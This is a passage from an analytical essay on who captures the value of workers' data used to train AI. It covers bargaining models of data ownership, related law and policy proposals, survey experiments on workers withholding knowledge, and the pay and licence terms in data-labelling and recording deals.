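Giving each worker ownership of her own work data is a popular remedy, and it was the policy that workers surveyed by Cullen and colleagues liked best. In their model, the firm and each worker then bargain over her wage and her data together. If they fail to agree, the firm loses both her labour and the right to use her recordings. Workers have no reason to hide what they know, because a better recording can't lower their own pay, though the recordings their colleagues sell can still lower it.

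### Three workers with the same skill

Suppose a firm employs three people, each producing θ = $100,000 a year with a bargaining share of γ = 0.5. Without AI, each earns $50,000. A recording of any one of them is enough to train a system that could produce α = $60,000 a year in any of their jobs, and recordings of the other two don't improve it.

One of the three now threatens to withhold her data. The firm would still have the other two recordings and its system would be just as good, so it would lose only $40,000 if she left. She gets half of that, $20,000, and so do her colleagues, who are in the same position. The firm would pay them the same if it owned all the recordings, so the right to sell her data adds nothing to her pay.

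A better system leaves the workers worse off. If α is $120,000, the firm uses the system in all three jobs and total output rises from $300,000 to $360,000. Each worker's data still adds nothing to what the other two supply, so all three earn zero and the firm keeps the whole $360,000.

Cullen and colleagues call the cause a competition externality. A worker who lets the firm use her data strengthens its fallback position in bargaining with everyone else, and she has no reason to include the harm to them in her price. The researchers prove that every worker ends up worse off than without AI, whatever her bargaining share, if there are at least three workers, all are equally skilled, and their data are perfect substitutes, so that the system depends only on the best single recording. Even workers who could claim the entire gain (γ = 1) would earn $40,000 when α is $60,000, compared with $100,000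 without AI.

The requirement of three workers matters because a firm with only two would pay extra to record the second. If it recorded just one, she could later threaten to withdraw the only copy, and she would keep her old wage of $50,000. Recording the other worker as well would remove that threat and save the firm $30,000. The second worker would get half of that saving through bargaining, which would raise her wage in the first of the model's two periods by $15,000. With three workers, the firm has a spare copy even if it leaves any one of them out, so no worker gets this bonus.

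Real recordings are rarely perfect substitutes, which makes the loss smaller. Suppose a system trained on one recording produces $40,000 a year, one trained on two produces $54,000, and one trained on three produces $60,000. If one of the three workers withdrew, the firm would still have the $54,000 system, so her data adds only $6,000 and she earns $23,000. Counted this way, the three contributions add up to only $18,000 of the $60,000. The support company's data may be close to this case, since newer chats seem to have added little to its assistant.

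The result could reverse if each recording were useless without the others. For example, a system might need a payroll specialist, a tax specialist and a benefits specialist, and fail if any of them withdrew. The same wage formula would give each of them $50,000 when α is $60,000, and $80,000 when it is $120,000. In the second case they would take $240,000 of the $360,000, leaving the firm with $120,000. That is less than the $150,000 it made before AI, so it would probably not build the system. Cullen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that workers' data are substitutes, which seems right for people who do the same job but more doubtful for a team of specialists.

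Economists had already found this kind of externality in consumer data. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies a platform that buys personal data from users who resemble one another. In its simplest example, there are two users, and information about either is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at only 1/2, so she is willing to sell. The users are so alike that her data reveals nearly everything about the second user, who then has almost nothing left to protect and will sell for about zero. The second user's data in turn reveals nearly everything about the first, so she can't charge more than about zero either. The platform gets both users' data for almost nothing, even if the second user values her privacy at far more than 1.

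Workers stand to lose wages rather than privacy, as the platform users studied by Acemoglu and colleagues do, but prices collapse in both cases because each person's data also reveals information about others. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, and that closing the data market sometimes leaves people better off. They also propose a mediator who would remove from each person's data whatever it reveals about others. That would work badly for workers, because the skill they share with colleagues is what the firm wants to buy.

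### What a joint veto is worth

Under collective data ownership, the workers decide together whether the firm may use their data and at what price. In Cullen and colleagues' version, they bargain as a single union over wages and data. If the talks fail, the firm gets neither their labour nor their data, so it earns nothing.

When α is $60,000, the three workers still produce $300,000, the union gets half, and each member earns $50,000, the same as before AI. When α is $120,000, output rises to $360,000, each member earns $60,000, and the firm's profit rises from $150,000 to $180,000. Cullen and colleagues kept both of their conclusions about ownership in the March 2026 revision.

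| Who controls the recordings | Each worker's wage if α = $60,000 | Each worker's wage if α = $120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes any (no AI) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| The firm | $20,000 | $0 |
| Each worker separately | $20,000 | $0 |
| The workers jointly | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| The workers jointly, but the firm already has an equally good system from outside data | $20,000 | $0 |

Control over the data matters more here than the ability to strike. A union that could call all three workers out on strike but couldn't stop the firm from using their recordings would get its members only $20,000 each, because a $60,000 system would still produce $180,000 during the strike.

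A group that controlled only the data, and let each member negotiate her own wage, would do much better than workers who sell separately. If α is $120,000, selling the data cuts the members' total wages from $150,000 a year to zero, so the group needs at least $150,000 a year for it. The firm gains $210,000 a year before paying for the data. Splitting the difference evenly gives a price of $180,000, or $60,000 each, which is what the full union got. A data cooperative that never negotiates wages might therefore protect its members about as well as a union, provided it renews the licence every year.

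### When the firm can get the data elsewhere

The joint veto is worth this much only if the firm has no other source of training data. In the model, AI quality is zero without the workers' data. Suppose instead that the firm already has a system, trained on public text, a vendor's archive or another company's staff, that can produce $60,000 in each job. If talks with the union fail, the firm still makes $180,000, so an agreement adds only $120,000. The union gets half, and each member earns $20,000, the same as if they had sold separately. This calculation, like the last row of the table, applies the model's wage formula to a case that Cullen and colleagues don't consider.

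Members of such a union are paid for how much their data would improve on the system the firm already has. If their data raised the system's output from $60,000 to $120,000 a job, each member would earn $30,000, half the gain. Output would have to reach $160,000 before they earned $50,000 again. Cullen and colleagues expect that even a very capable AI would need examples from a particular workplace, or at least would learn faster with them. That is plausible for an account manager's knowledge of her clients, but much less so for how to write a polite email.

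A worker who sells separately does the same damage to her colleagues. Suppose one of the three workers leaves the union and sells her recording on her own when α is $60,000. The firm can then cut all three wages from $50,000 to $20,000, which saves it $90,000 a year. She loses $30,000 a year in wages, so any price between $30,000 and $90,000 a year leaves both her and the firm better off. The other two also lose $30,000 each and have nothing left to sell. Each worker therefore has a reason to sell before someone else does, and a worker who expects a colleague to sell might as well accept almost any price.

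Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that workers' data can differ greatly in value, which could set members against one another in a union that owns the data collectively. Suppose a union has three members, one who produces $100,000 a year and two who produce $80,000 each, and the AI system is no better than any of them. The union gets $130,000. An even split, which in the paper's model keeps everyone willing to share knowledge, gives each member about $43,300. The best worker earned $50,000 before AI, so she would be the most likely to leave, and the firm would want her recording most. Paying members in proportion to their output would return her to $50,000 but give her nothing extra for supplying the best examples.

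Workers also face the ownership problem that Ekelhart and colleagues raised, because they usually make their data with the firm's equipment and intellectual property.

### Who owns work data now

In the United States, the employer has the better claim by default. The work-for-hire doctrine gives employers the copyright in what their employees produce, unless the two sides expressly agree otherwise. Courts also tend to find that an employee hired to solve a problem has an implied duty to hand over the patent on her solution.

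Law professor Ajunwa (2025) argues in *AI and Captured Capital* that these doctrines don't settle who owns work data, because they cover finished products, such as a report or an invention, whereas keystrokes and call recordings capture the process of producing them. This distinction weakens the employer's claim but does little for the worker's. Copyright excludes procedures and methods, so a worker can't own her way of handling an angry customer either. The employer has the recording and can use it unless some other rule prevents it.

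Ajunwa also considers John Locke's theory that people own what they make with their labour, and finds it inadequate. Someone would have to price each worker's contribution, which could undermine solidarity, and much of the value appears only once a firm combines many people's data. She accepts that her reasoning does not fit easily with US law, which mostly values property individually.

Privacy law rarely protects workers. In *Data Rights for Workers* (2026), Kim and Leavitt attribute this to the law's origins in consumer protection. Of 19 recent state data protection laws, only California's covers workers, according to *Regulating Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2026), The Regulatory Review's account of their article. Employees, contractors and job applicants there can find out what data a company has collected about them, ask the company to correct or delete it, and opt out of its sale.

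Rights like these give workers individual control, so the competition externality applies to them. If one agent deletes her call recordings, the firm still has everyone else's. Kim and Leavitt also argue that a general right to delete records doesn't suit a workplace, because employers have legitimate reasons to keep complete personnel files. They add that consumer privacy laws don't cover data from which a company has removed people's identities. An employer could use such data to watch for union organising, and could presumably also train AI on it, because a transcript without the agent's name still shows how she calmed a customer.

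After Spirit Airlines collapsed in 2026, it sold Google employee records, tax forms, internal messages and millions of emails for $10 million, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. The flight attendants' union objected, and experts told Law360 that the objection raised novel legal questions (*Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection*). A federal judge approved the sale in November, after the union and Google agreed on a covenant meant to anonymise the data. The covenant protects the workers' privacy, but Google still gets any know-how the messages contain.

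Lawmakers in Washington State have since proposed a Worker Data Privacy Act that would forbid employers to sell even anonymised workplace records. Wilkins quotes its sponsor, Mary Fosse, as complaining that employers can now treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". A ban would go further than a right to consent. In the model, banning the use of work data returns every worker to $50,000 but gives up the extra output of a system that is better than the workers.

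### Proposals for deciding together

Kim and Leavitt want the law to recognise workers' collective interest in their data, because an employer that builds a management system from some workers' records applies it to everyone. For example, workers' representatives would have access to the data employers use to set wages and could push firms to justify what they collect. Kim and Leavitt offer no detailed model, but they cite a German rule that employers must consult workers about planned technological changes. Consultation is weaker than the veto in Cullen and colleagues' model because an employer can hear objections and still train the system, so its fallback stays the same unless the delay is costly.

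Most US workers have no union, and even those who do can't be sure their employer will bargain over automated management systems. The National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects employees' right to bargain collectively, doesn't clearly require it, as the Roosevelt Institute points out in *Significant Decisions*.

Ajunwa proposes elected data councils, each of which would bargain with a single firm over what data it collects and how it uses that data. The councils would be separate from unions, and because she treats the data as a stake in the company, nobody would have to work out which worker owns which part. The calculation above suggests that such a council could protect wages without negotiating them, as long as it had a real veto. She takes seriously the criticism that company directors have little incentive to protect workers beyond what serves shareholders, so she also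 proposes licensing by groups of workers across a whole sector. Sector-wide licensing deals better with the outside-data problem, because a firm in a dispute with its own staff couldn't buy the same recordings from a competitor's staff.

Her third proposal is a guaranteed income for displaced workers, paid for by a tax on companies that plan to automate. Workers would not need leverage over an employer to receive it, but the International Labour Organization would have to persuade its member countries to levy the tax.

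*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policy directions. If individuals held that property and could sell it separately, three similar workers would still get $20,000 each. To get more, they would need some way to pool it.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) set out the broadest plan for pooling in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They therefore propose that journalists, researchers and artists form joint ventures that hold their data, negotiate licences with AI companies and block unlicensed training on it. Researchers would develop methods for estimating how much a data set improves a model, so that sellers could judge offers.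 The position paper doesn't test whether such ventures would hold together, and a group that can't stop companies from copying its members' published work would have little to withhold.

Vincent and colleagues suspect that the most basic obstacle is antitrust law, which generally forbids competing sellers from agreeing on a price. US law exempts employees who bargain collectively, but it treats independent contractors as separate businesses. Many people who produce training data to order are contractors, so the workers who sell their data most directly have the weakest right to sell it together. Vincent and colleagues want the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, which enforce antitrust law, to issue guidance or a "safe harbor" rule that permits joint data ventures. They concede that worker cartels could harm markets. A group that controlled all the data for an occupation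 might hold out for a price so high that a useful system wouldn't be built. This danger can't arise in the model, because its firm and union always reach a deal.

*Cartels With Benefits* (2026), an article on the law and economics site Truth on the Market, opposes extending the labour exemption to contractors. It lists data trainers alongside truck owner-operators, estate agents and small-business owners, whose investments and dependence on particular buyers vary widely. If the exemption covered anyone at a sufficient bargaining disadvantage, courts or agencies would have to decide how much is enough. This is a serious objection to a general exemption, but it has less force against one limited to people whom companies hire to produce training data, since a regulator could identify them by the work they do. Under the narrow exemption, a consultant who sells an archive of her old reports would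 still have to negotiate alone.

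## How workers respond when they know their work trains AI

An employee who has no right to the recordings of her work can still withhold some of what she knows. She can settle a difficult case in an unrecorded phone call, or leave her best shortcut out of the team's documentation. But withholding no longer protects her pay once the firm has trained a good system on her methods, so she has to use this leverage early, perhaps before she knows that anyone wants to train AI on her work.

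### The machinist who works slowly

Factory workers faced a similar choice long before computers. Suppose a machinist earns 50 cents for each part and makes 40 a day, for $20. She finds a better way to hold the part and could now make 60 a day, for $30. If she does, her employer will see that the job takes less time than he thought and may cut the rate to 33 cents. She would then have to make 60 parts to earn about the same $20, so she keeps making 40. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good work today raises the standard she has to meet tomorrow. Frederick Taylor, an engineer known for timing factory workers with a stopwatch, condemned holding back output as "systematic soldiering", though he understood why workers did it.

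Holding back output works only if the whole shop does it. If one machinist makes 60 parts a day, the employer learns that the job can be done that fast and can then cut everyone's rate. Workers therefore often pressure colleagues who work too fast.

Dean Furman, who trains South African companies to use AI, described the same reasoning to the technology news site TechCentral. He said managers are delighted when a task that took two days takes 20 minutes, but the employee would rather they didn't find out, because she would look less valuable. Furman added that many managers can't tell when employees hide the time they save, because they don't know how long the task should take with AI.

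Workers have more to lose by showing what they can do when their work is recorded to train AI than when they are paid by the piece. An employer who cuts the piece rate still needs the machinist, but one with a good recording may not need the worker at all.

### When hiding is worth the trouble

Cullen and colleagues built this choice into their bargaining model. Hiding knowledge takes a worker some effort, and it brings her nothing until the second period, when a worse AI system means a higher wage. She hides it if

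cost of hiding < ψ × γ × (AI quality if she shares − AI quality if she hides)

where ψ (psi) is how much the future matters to her compared with the present.

A worker gains less from hiding her skills when her colleagues reveal theirs. Suppose recordings from one of three workers train a system worth $40,000 a year, recordings from two train one worth $54,000, and recordings from all three train one worth $60,000. With a bargaining share of one half, a worker whose colleagues reveal nothing protects $20,000 a year by hiding, worth about $154,000 over ten years at 5 percent interest. If both colleagues have revealed everything, hiding protects only $3,000 a year, or about $23,000 over the same period, and she may well decide it isn't worth the effort. Cullen and colleagues prove that, in general, each worker wants to reveal more when the others do. Workers can therefore keep hiding their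 skills where everyone expects it, but begin revealing them once a few others do.

They also prove that hiding can hurt everybody. Suppose workers can hide all their knowledge at no cost, anything they reveal improves the AI system, and the system never outperforms any of them. Suppose also that both sides get some of the gain from an agreement. Then each worker does best by revealing nothing, whatever her colleagues do, because her current wage is already fixed and revealing knowledge can only lower her next one. Output in the model equals the knowledge that workers use, so the firm produces nothing and pays no wages in the first period. It has no data either, so the second period is the same as it would be without AI. If three workers would otherwise each produce $100,000, they would lose $50,000 each and the firm would lose $150,000.

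Real workers are unlikely to go that far. An agent who solved no problems would soon lose her job, and she can usually help a customer without leaving a usable account of how she did it. The theorem is more useful for explaining where the loss comes from. The firm can't credibly promise not to use the recordings, and in this case it would be better off if it could. At the other extreme, workers who don't know their recordings train AI continue to share everything, and the firm keeps the gains until they find out.

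### What two videos changed

To see how workers respond when they learn that their work trains AI, the researchers recruited 1,039 full-time US employees in early 2025 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. A random half watched a two-minute animation about AI that handles customer chats, expense reports and slide decks. The other half watched nearly the same animation with an added explanation that employers own the recordings of such work and can train AI on them. Both versions warned that AI might do some of the viewer's tasks, so that warning alone can't explain a difference between the groups. But several parts of the explanation could, since the second group also learned that AI can keep using their skill after they leave.

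Both groups then answered questions about their own jobs, some about sharing knowledge with their employer and others about how they would behave if the employer monitored their work.

| Response | Without the explanation | With the explanation | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to record a demonstration | 12.2% | 14.7% | 24% |
| Unwilling to document work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | 3% |
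| Unwilling to accept more monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% | 7% |
| Unwilling to share work-related personal messages | 18.2% | 23.9% | 8% |
| Unwilling to share personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% | 6% |
| Would work more slowly | 11.4% | 13.3% | 36% |
| Would do lower-quality work | 7.5% | 7.7% | 88% |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% | 6% |

Cullen and colleagues average the five kinds of refusal into a withholding index, which rose by about a third, from 12.8 to 17.2 percent. This increase is unlikely to be due to chance. A similar index for working slower, worse or more secretively rose by 18 percent, but that increase is statistically insignificant, meaning it could easily arise even if the explanation had no effect. In their introduction, the researchers say informed workers were more likely to withhold recorded demonstrations, but by their own test that difference could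 be due to chance.

The pattern fits the ratchet effect. Workers lose little by keeping a method off the record, whereas slow or sloppy work can cost them a bonus. The response is also modest, since more than four in five informed workers still didn't object to a typical request.

### Choices with something at stake

These answers only show what participants say they would do. A person who has just watched a video about employers copying her skills may guess what the researchers expect, and she gives up nothing by saying that she would refuse. The researchers therefore turned to paid survey-taking, the work that all participants were doing at that moment. AI systems that imitate survey takers already compete for that work.

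The researchers first asked participants for permission to use that day's answers to develop AI, without mentioning payment. Of those who had seen the explanation, 8.0 percent refused, compared with 5.1 percent of those who had not. The difference was small, with borderline statistical support.

They then asked what participants would charge for a 100-minute follow-up survey meant for training an AI model of their own preferences. Before asking, the researchers reminded a random half of participants that they might use other people's data if the price was too high. Without the reminder, participants asked for an average of $49 if they hadn't received the explanation and $63 if they had. With the reminder, the averages were $37 and $42. Neither gap between informed and uninformed workers is statistically significant, and the researchers report no test of the reminder itself. Still, informed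 workers who got the reminder asked for about a third less than those who didn't, as one would expect from sellers who know they are replaceable.

Cullen and colleagues describe these questions as incentive compatible, meaning that an honest answer is also the most profitable one. That description seems too strong for the question about price, because someone who would do the survey for $40 has an incentive to ask for $50 if the buyer might pay it.

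The March 2026 draft has a cleaner test and a much larger effect. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the researchers offered 971 Prolific participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41 percent refused the money, compared with 25 percent of those who had not. Those who had seen it were also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay. With nearly 500 people in each group, the 16-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

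It isn't clear why the drafts differ so much. The earlier video covered only workplace records, while the later one also covered how AI can learn from participants' own survey answers. That could explain why the gap between the groups grew, but not why refusals rose from 5 to 25 percent in the group that wasn't shown the explanation, especially since the later offer came with $10. Perhaps the bonus made people realise that their answers were worth something, or made them suspicious. The participants or the public mood may also have changed.

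Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, the experiment can show that learning about AI training changes what people are willing to sell. But its sample of paid survey takers is a poor guide to how many employees would hold back at work. In the 2025 sample, 72 percent managed somebody, and 34 percent belonged to a union, compared with about a tenth of all US workers. Participants were also used to selling information about themselves. A survey taker who turns down a researcher's offer does so privately and loses only $10, whereas an employee who refuses her manager risks her main income. But the employee also has much more to protect, so the experiment could either overstate or understate how many employees would hold back.

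### Support for each ownership rule

Learning about AI training also made people less satisfied with the current rules. The share who strongly disagreed that paying for work entitles an employer to the by-products of that work, including recordings, rose from 5.8 to 11.3 percent.

The researchers then described three alternative policies to the informed group. In their chart, 64 percent supported letting each worker decide whether to sell her data, 46 percent supported joint decisions by workers in the same role, and 46 percent supported a ban on training AI with work data. In the text of the same draft, they put support for the first policy at about 70 percent and write that most workers backed all three, which doesn't match the chart. Opposition was highest for joint decisions, at 17 percent.

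When asked how big a pay cut they would accept in return for ownership or the ban, roughly seven in ten participants chose none. The average was 2.1 percent of salary for individual ownership, 1.1 percent for joint ownership and 0.5 percent for the ban.

In the researchers' model, individual ownership can leave every worker worse off, because one worker's sale weakens her colleagues' bargaining power. Their descriptions of the policies didn't mention this, so we can learn little from the popularity of individual ownership about what workers would choose if they knew. The researchers also asked these questions only of people who had just seen the explanation, so there is no comparison group.

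### Counting saboteurs

Companies that sell or review business software report far more resistance. The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey that Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, ran with the research firm Workplace Intelligence in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,200 employees surveyed in the US and Europe, 29 percent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, as did 44 percent of the Gen Z workers among them (Writer, 2026). The Gen Z figure was 41 percent in the previous year's survey, according to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions Tension and Sabotage* (2025).

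The word "sabotaging" covers a wide range of behaviour. Writer's examples include entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds skipping AI training. Only some of the behaviour was sabotage in the ordinary sense. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) lists examples of this kind, such as tampering with performance reviews or deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad. But a worker who pastes a contract into ChatGPT because the approved tool is worse is giving information away, not withholding it. TechCentral makes a similar point, and cautions that Writer, which commissioned the research, profits when companies adopt AI faster.

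Writer published examples of sabotage but not the exact wording of its question, and its other figures suggest that the label is loose. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotage, but 35 percent had put proprietary information into public AI tools, which is one of the examples. At least some employees therefore did something on the list without being counted as saboteurs.

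Fear of losing their job was the most common motive in the 2026 survey, but only 30 percent of the self-described saboteurs gave it, or about 9 percent of all employees surveyed. Another 28 percent of the saboteurs cited security concerns. Writer surveyed only employees who already used generative AI at work, so the results exclude anyone who had avoided it entirely.

In a June 2026 survey of 1,005 US workers by Software Finder, a site that helps businesses choose software, half said they were actively resisting new AI tools (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). This figure is still higher because the survey asked about resistance rather than sabotage. Fear of becoming replaceable was the reason for 45 percent, and 13 percent of workers admitted to pretending to use AI while doing the task by hand.

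Employers can penalize such resistance. In Writer's survey, 60 percent of executives planned to lay off people who can't or won't use AI, and 77 percent would not consider them for promotion. In the model, these penalties correspond to a higher cost of hiding.

These surveys measured attitudes to using AI, and their published results don't show how many workers hold back knowledge to keep it out of training data. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered a better test in *Creating AI Coworkers*, an experiment in which a large consulting firm is inviting about 5,000 employees to build AI agents trained on their own knowledge. In half of the roughly 300 teams, employees learn that they can get credit for their agents, including recognition, better chances of promotion and intellectual property they can take with them if they leave. The other teams hear nothing about credit. The firm also tells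 a random half of employees that it may combine similar agents, and tells the rest that their agents will compete.

Employees can make their decision depend on how many similar colleagues sign up, which tests whether people share more when others do. The trial runs until July 2027 and has no published results yet. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expect only 10 to 20 percent of those invited to answer, so the findings would describe 500 to 1,000 consultants who were interested enough to open the survey.

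## What buyers pay for work data, and on what terms

Pay for training AI varies widely. On 4 December 2026, recruiting platforms were advertising $24 to $300 an hour for people in law, medicine and finance to do this work, while some people who label images earn a few dollars a day. Contract terms vary much less. Most sellers get a single payment, and the buyer can keep using the data indefinitely.

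### Pay by the hour

Annotators, who label images, transcribe audio and rate chatbot answers, earn the least. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. At the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours a week reduce pay to $13.59 for each hour at the computer, and eight reduce it to $11.76. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the sample may lean towards people with complaints.

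*An AI job boom?* (Yang, 2026) describes interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia. Most did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images for self-driving cars, for as little as A$6 a day. People in rich countries with doctorates or similar qualifications can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but those tasks are rare. One interviewee gave this reason for continuing: "If I don't make this money, someone else will". A seller who thinks this way will accept almost any price, as the model of competing sellers predicts.

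Platforms decide what a task pays. Mushro (2025) writes in *From Double to Triple Burden* that some annotation firms base rates on typical hourly earnings, so pay depends on what workers could earn elsewhere rather than on how useful the data is. Mushro, who is affiliated with the data vendor Sapien AI, surveyed 30 annotators in Latin America, and half of them were paid only sometimes or infrequently. Audio of Spanish speakers from Spain can pay more than three times as much as audio from Latin America. Mushro attributes this to customers' preference for European Spanish, so buyers' demand also affects pay.

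Experts with credentials earn far more than generalists. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to help train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In its advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, the recruiting platform Mercor offers $50 to $60 an hour to postgraduate students and to graduates with two or three years' experience. They write research questions, answers and evaluation materials for 10 to 20 hours a week as independent contractors, and Mercor can end the project early.

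The same skill can fetch very different rates. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares the median rates that platforms advertise. In a typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered US residents 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. For law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's rate was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. That category could include both a surgeon and a bookkeeper, which probably explains part of the gap. Advertised rates also don't cover all of the work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that many remote AI trainers in Europe and the US aren't paid for their own training or for meetings. One of them spent two hours preparing for a project that never happened.

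All of these payments are for time. A developer pays the payroll specialist the same for an afternoon of writing grading rules whether it uses them in one training run or a thousand. Even if it hires her again every month, it pays only once for each month's work.

### Is $400 an hour enough?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median lawyer's pay at $151,160 a year in May 2024, or about $73 an hour for full-time work. The training job therefore pays a lawyer earning the median about $327 an hour more than her usual work. The break-even method can show how many hours of training work would make up for a lower wage later.

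If she gets half of what she produces, her output is worth about $302,000 a year. If her training work leads to a system that could produce a tenth of that without her, she loses $15,116 a year. Over ten years, discounted at 5 percent a year, the loss is about $117,000. She needs 357 hours of training work to cover it, which is nine weeks full-time or 18 weeks at 20 hours a week. If the system could produce half of her output, she would need about 1,780 hours, or more than ten months full-time. Few contracts that the buyer can end early are likely to last that long.

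She may still be right to take the job, because if she refuses, the developer will hire another attorney who answers the advertisement. Her later wage would fall anyway, and she would have turned down $400 an hour. The loss to the profession is much larger than the loss to the sellers. If a hundred lawyers each worked 357 hours, the developer would pay them about $14 million. If the resulting system lowered the pay of 800,000 US lawyers by just 1 percent, they would lose about $1.2 billion a year.

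### Royalty-free and irrevocable

Other people sell recordings of their everyday lives. In September 2025 an app called Neon Mobile climbed to second place among social apps in Apple's US store by paying people to record their phone calls. It paid 15 cents a minute ($9 an hour), or 30 cents ($18 an hour) if both callers used the app, up to $30 a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025). In marketing quoted in 9to5Mac's *Bizarre app that pays you to share your audio calls*, the company told users that telecom companies were profiting from their data and "you deserve a cut".

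Users did not get a share of later revenue. The American Bazaar quotes the licence they granted, a "worldwide, exclusive, irrevocable, transferable, royalty-free, fully paid right and license". Users therefore could not withdraw a recording, and Neon owed them nothing more however often it resold it. As heise online's *For AI training* points out, the exclusive licence also stopped them from selling the same recording to anyone else. A recording is non-rival, so its owner could in principle sell it to many buyers, but under these terms only Neon could do so. Neon also did not promise to restrict the recordings to AI training.

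Within days Neon took its servers offline because a security flaw had let users see one another's data. The OECD's incident monitor lists the case as a realised harm in *Controversy Over Neon App Selling User Call Recordings for AI Training* (2025), partly because some people on the calls may not have fully consented.

Claru AI is a data marketplace run by the AI company Reka. Under its *Content Submission, Likeness Release, and Indemnity Terms*, people who upload photos, video, audio or documents grant rights on a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, transferable, sublicensable, royalty-free basis". Claru and everyone it supplies may use the material for any lawful purpose, including selling it and training AI models on it. The uploader also confirms that every identifiable person in the recording has given up any claim to "royalties, fees, residuals, profit participation, or additional compensation".

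Claru accepts no duty to delete or recall material unless the law requires it. If somebody in the recording sues, the uploader has to cover the costs. If the terms conflict with another agreement, the reading most favourable to Claru applies as far as the law allows. These terms would be hard on an electrician who uploads a video of a rewiring. She needs permission from the apprentice who appears in it, and possibly from her employer and the homeowner, and she bears all of that risk for a payment that never increases.

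Workers can end up granting such a licence without selling anything. Terros makes an app that employers license for their staff. Its *User Terms of Service* give the employer ownership of whatever an employee creates on the job. The employee also grants Terros a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free license" over her content for developing its services, including by training AI.

The data marketplace Kled also trades in office records. Kled's *The company that will solve the 100 trillion human data problem* lists anonymised Slack conversations from engineering, consulting and accounting firms among the company's datasets, along with clips from ordinary people's phones.

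### Publishers sell for a few years at a time

Owners of finished works have negotiated better terms. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins confirmed a deal that let an AI company train on some of its books. Authors could accept or refuse $2,500 a book for a three-year licence, and the publisher received the same amount. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, runs for five years and could be worth more than $250 million, according to the *Journal*. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft that year for an initial fee of more than $10 million and further payments in each of the next three years.

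These sales are time-limited, and the payments in Informa's deal recur only until the term ends. Publishers are the only sellers here with much say in the price, which they negotiate directly with AI companies. They have this bargaining power because each one holds thousands of works and can withhold them all at once, much like the workers who own their data collectively. A reporter at the *Journal* can't withhold her own articles, because News Corp owns what its staff write. The HarperCollins authors could refuse the deal but couldn't bargain over the price.

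### What one purchase allows

Publishers sell licences partly because it is unclear what AI companies may legally do without one. In the best-known US case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and bought millions of printed books, which it scanned and then threw away.

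In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were both fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he ruled that the company had no right to build a permanent library out of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

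Anthropic paid $3,000 per book to settle a piracy claim, and US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the figure should not be treated as the going rate for training on a book. The settlement covered only past conduct and did not license future training. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a used copy of each book for a few dollars, scanned it and trained every later model on it. The author would have earned only the ordinary royalty from the copy's first sale.

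Other judges have been less favorable to AI companies. Two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued offered too little evidence of harm. But he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, since a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Alsup had rejected that argument and compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write well. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used summaries of court decisions from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing research tool. Westlaw's staff lawyers wrote those summaries, but the right to sue belonged to Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters.

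Chhabria's argument comes closest to what worries workers, because it concerns competition from the trained system. But copyright protects only the words of a chat or a report, so the skill behind them is free to copy. People who sell unpublished recordings are also protected by the fact that a developer can't get the recordings without someone's permission. Fair use excuses copying, but it gives nobody a right to enter a company's files or break a contract. A worker with a private archive can therefore charge for access even if the courts side with Alsup, though granting a licence like Claru's gives up that advantage all at once.

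### Why nobody knows the right price

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she has no need to pay for it. The problem is especially bad for work data, because the only full test of their value is to train a model with and without them and compare the results.

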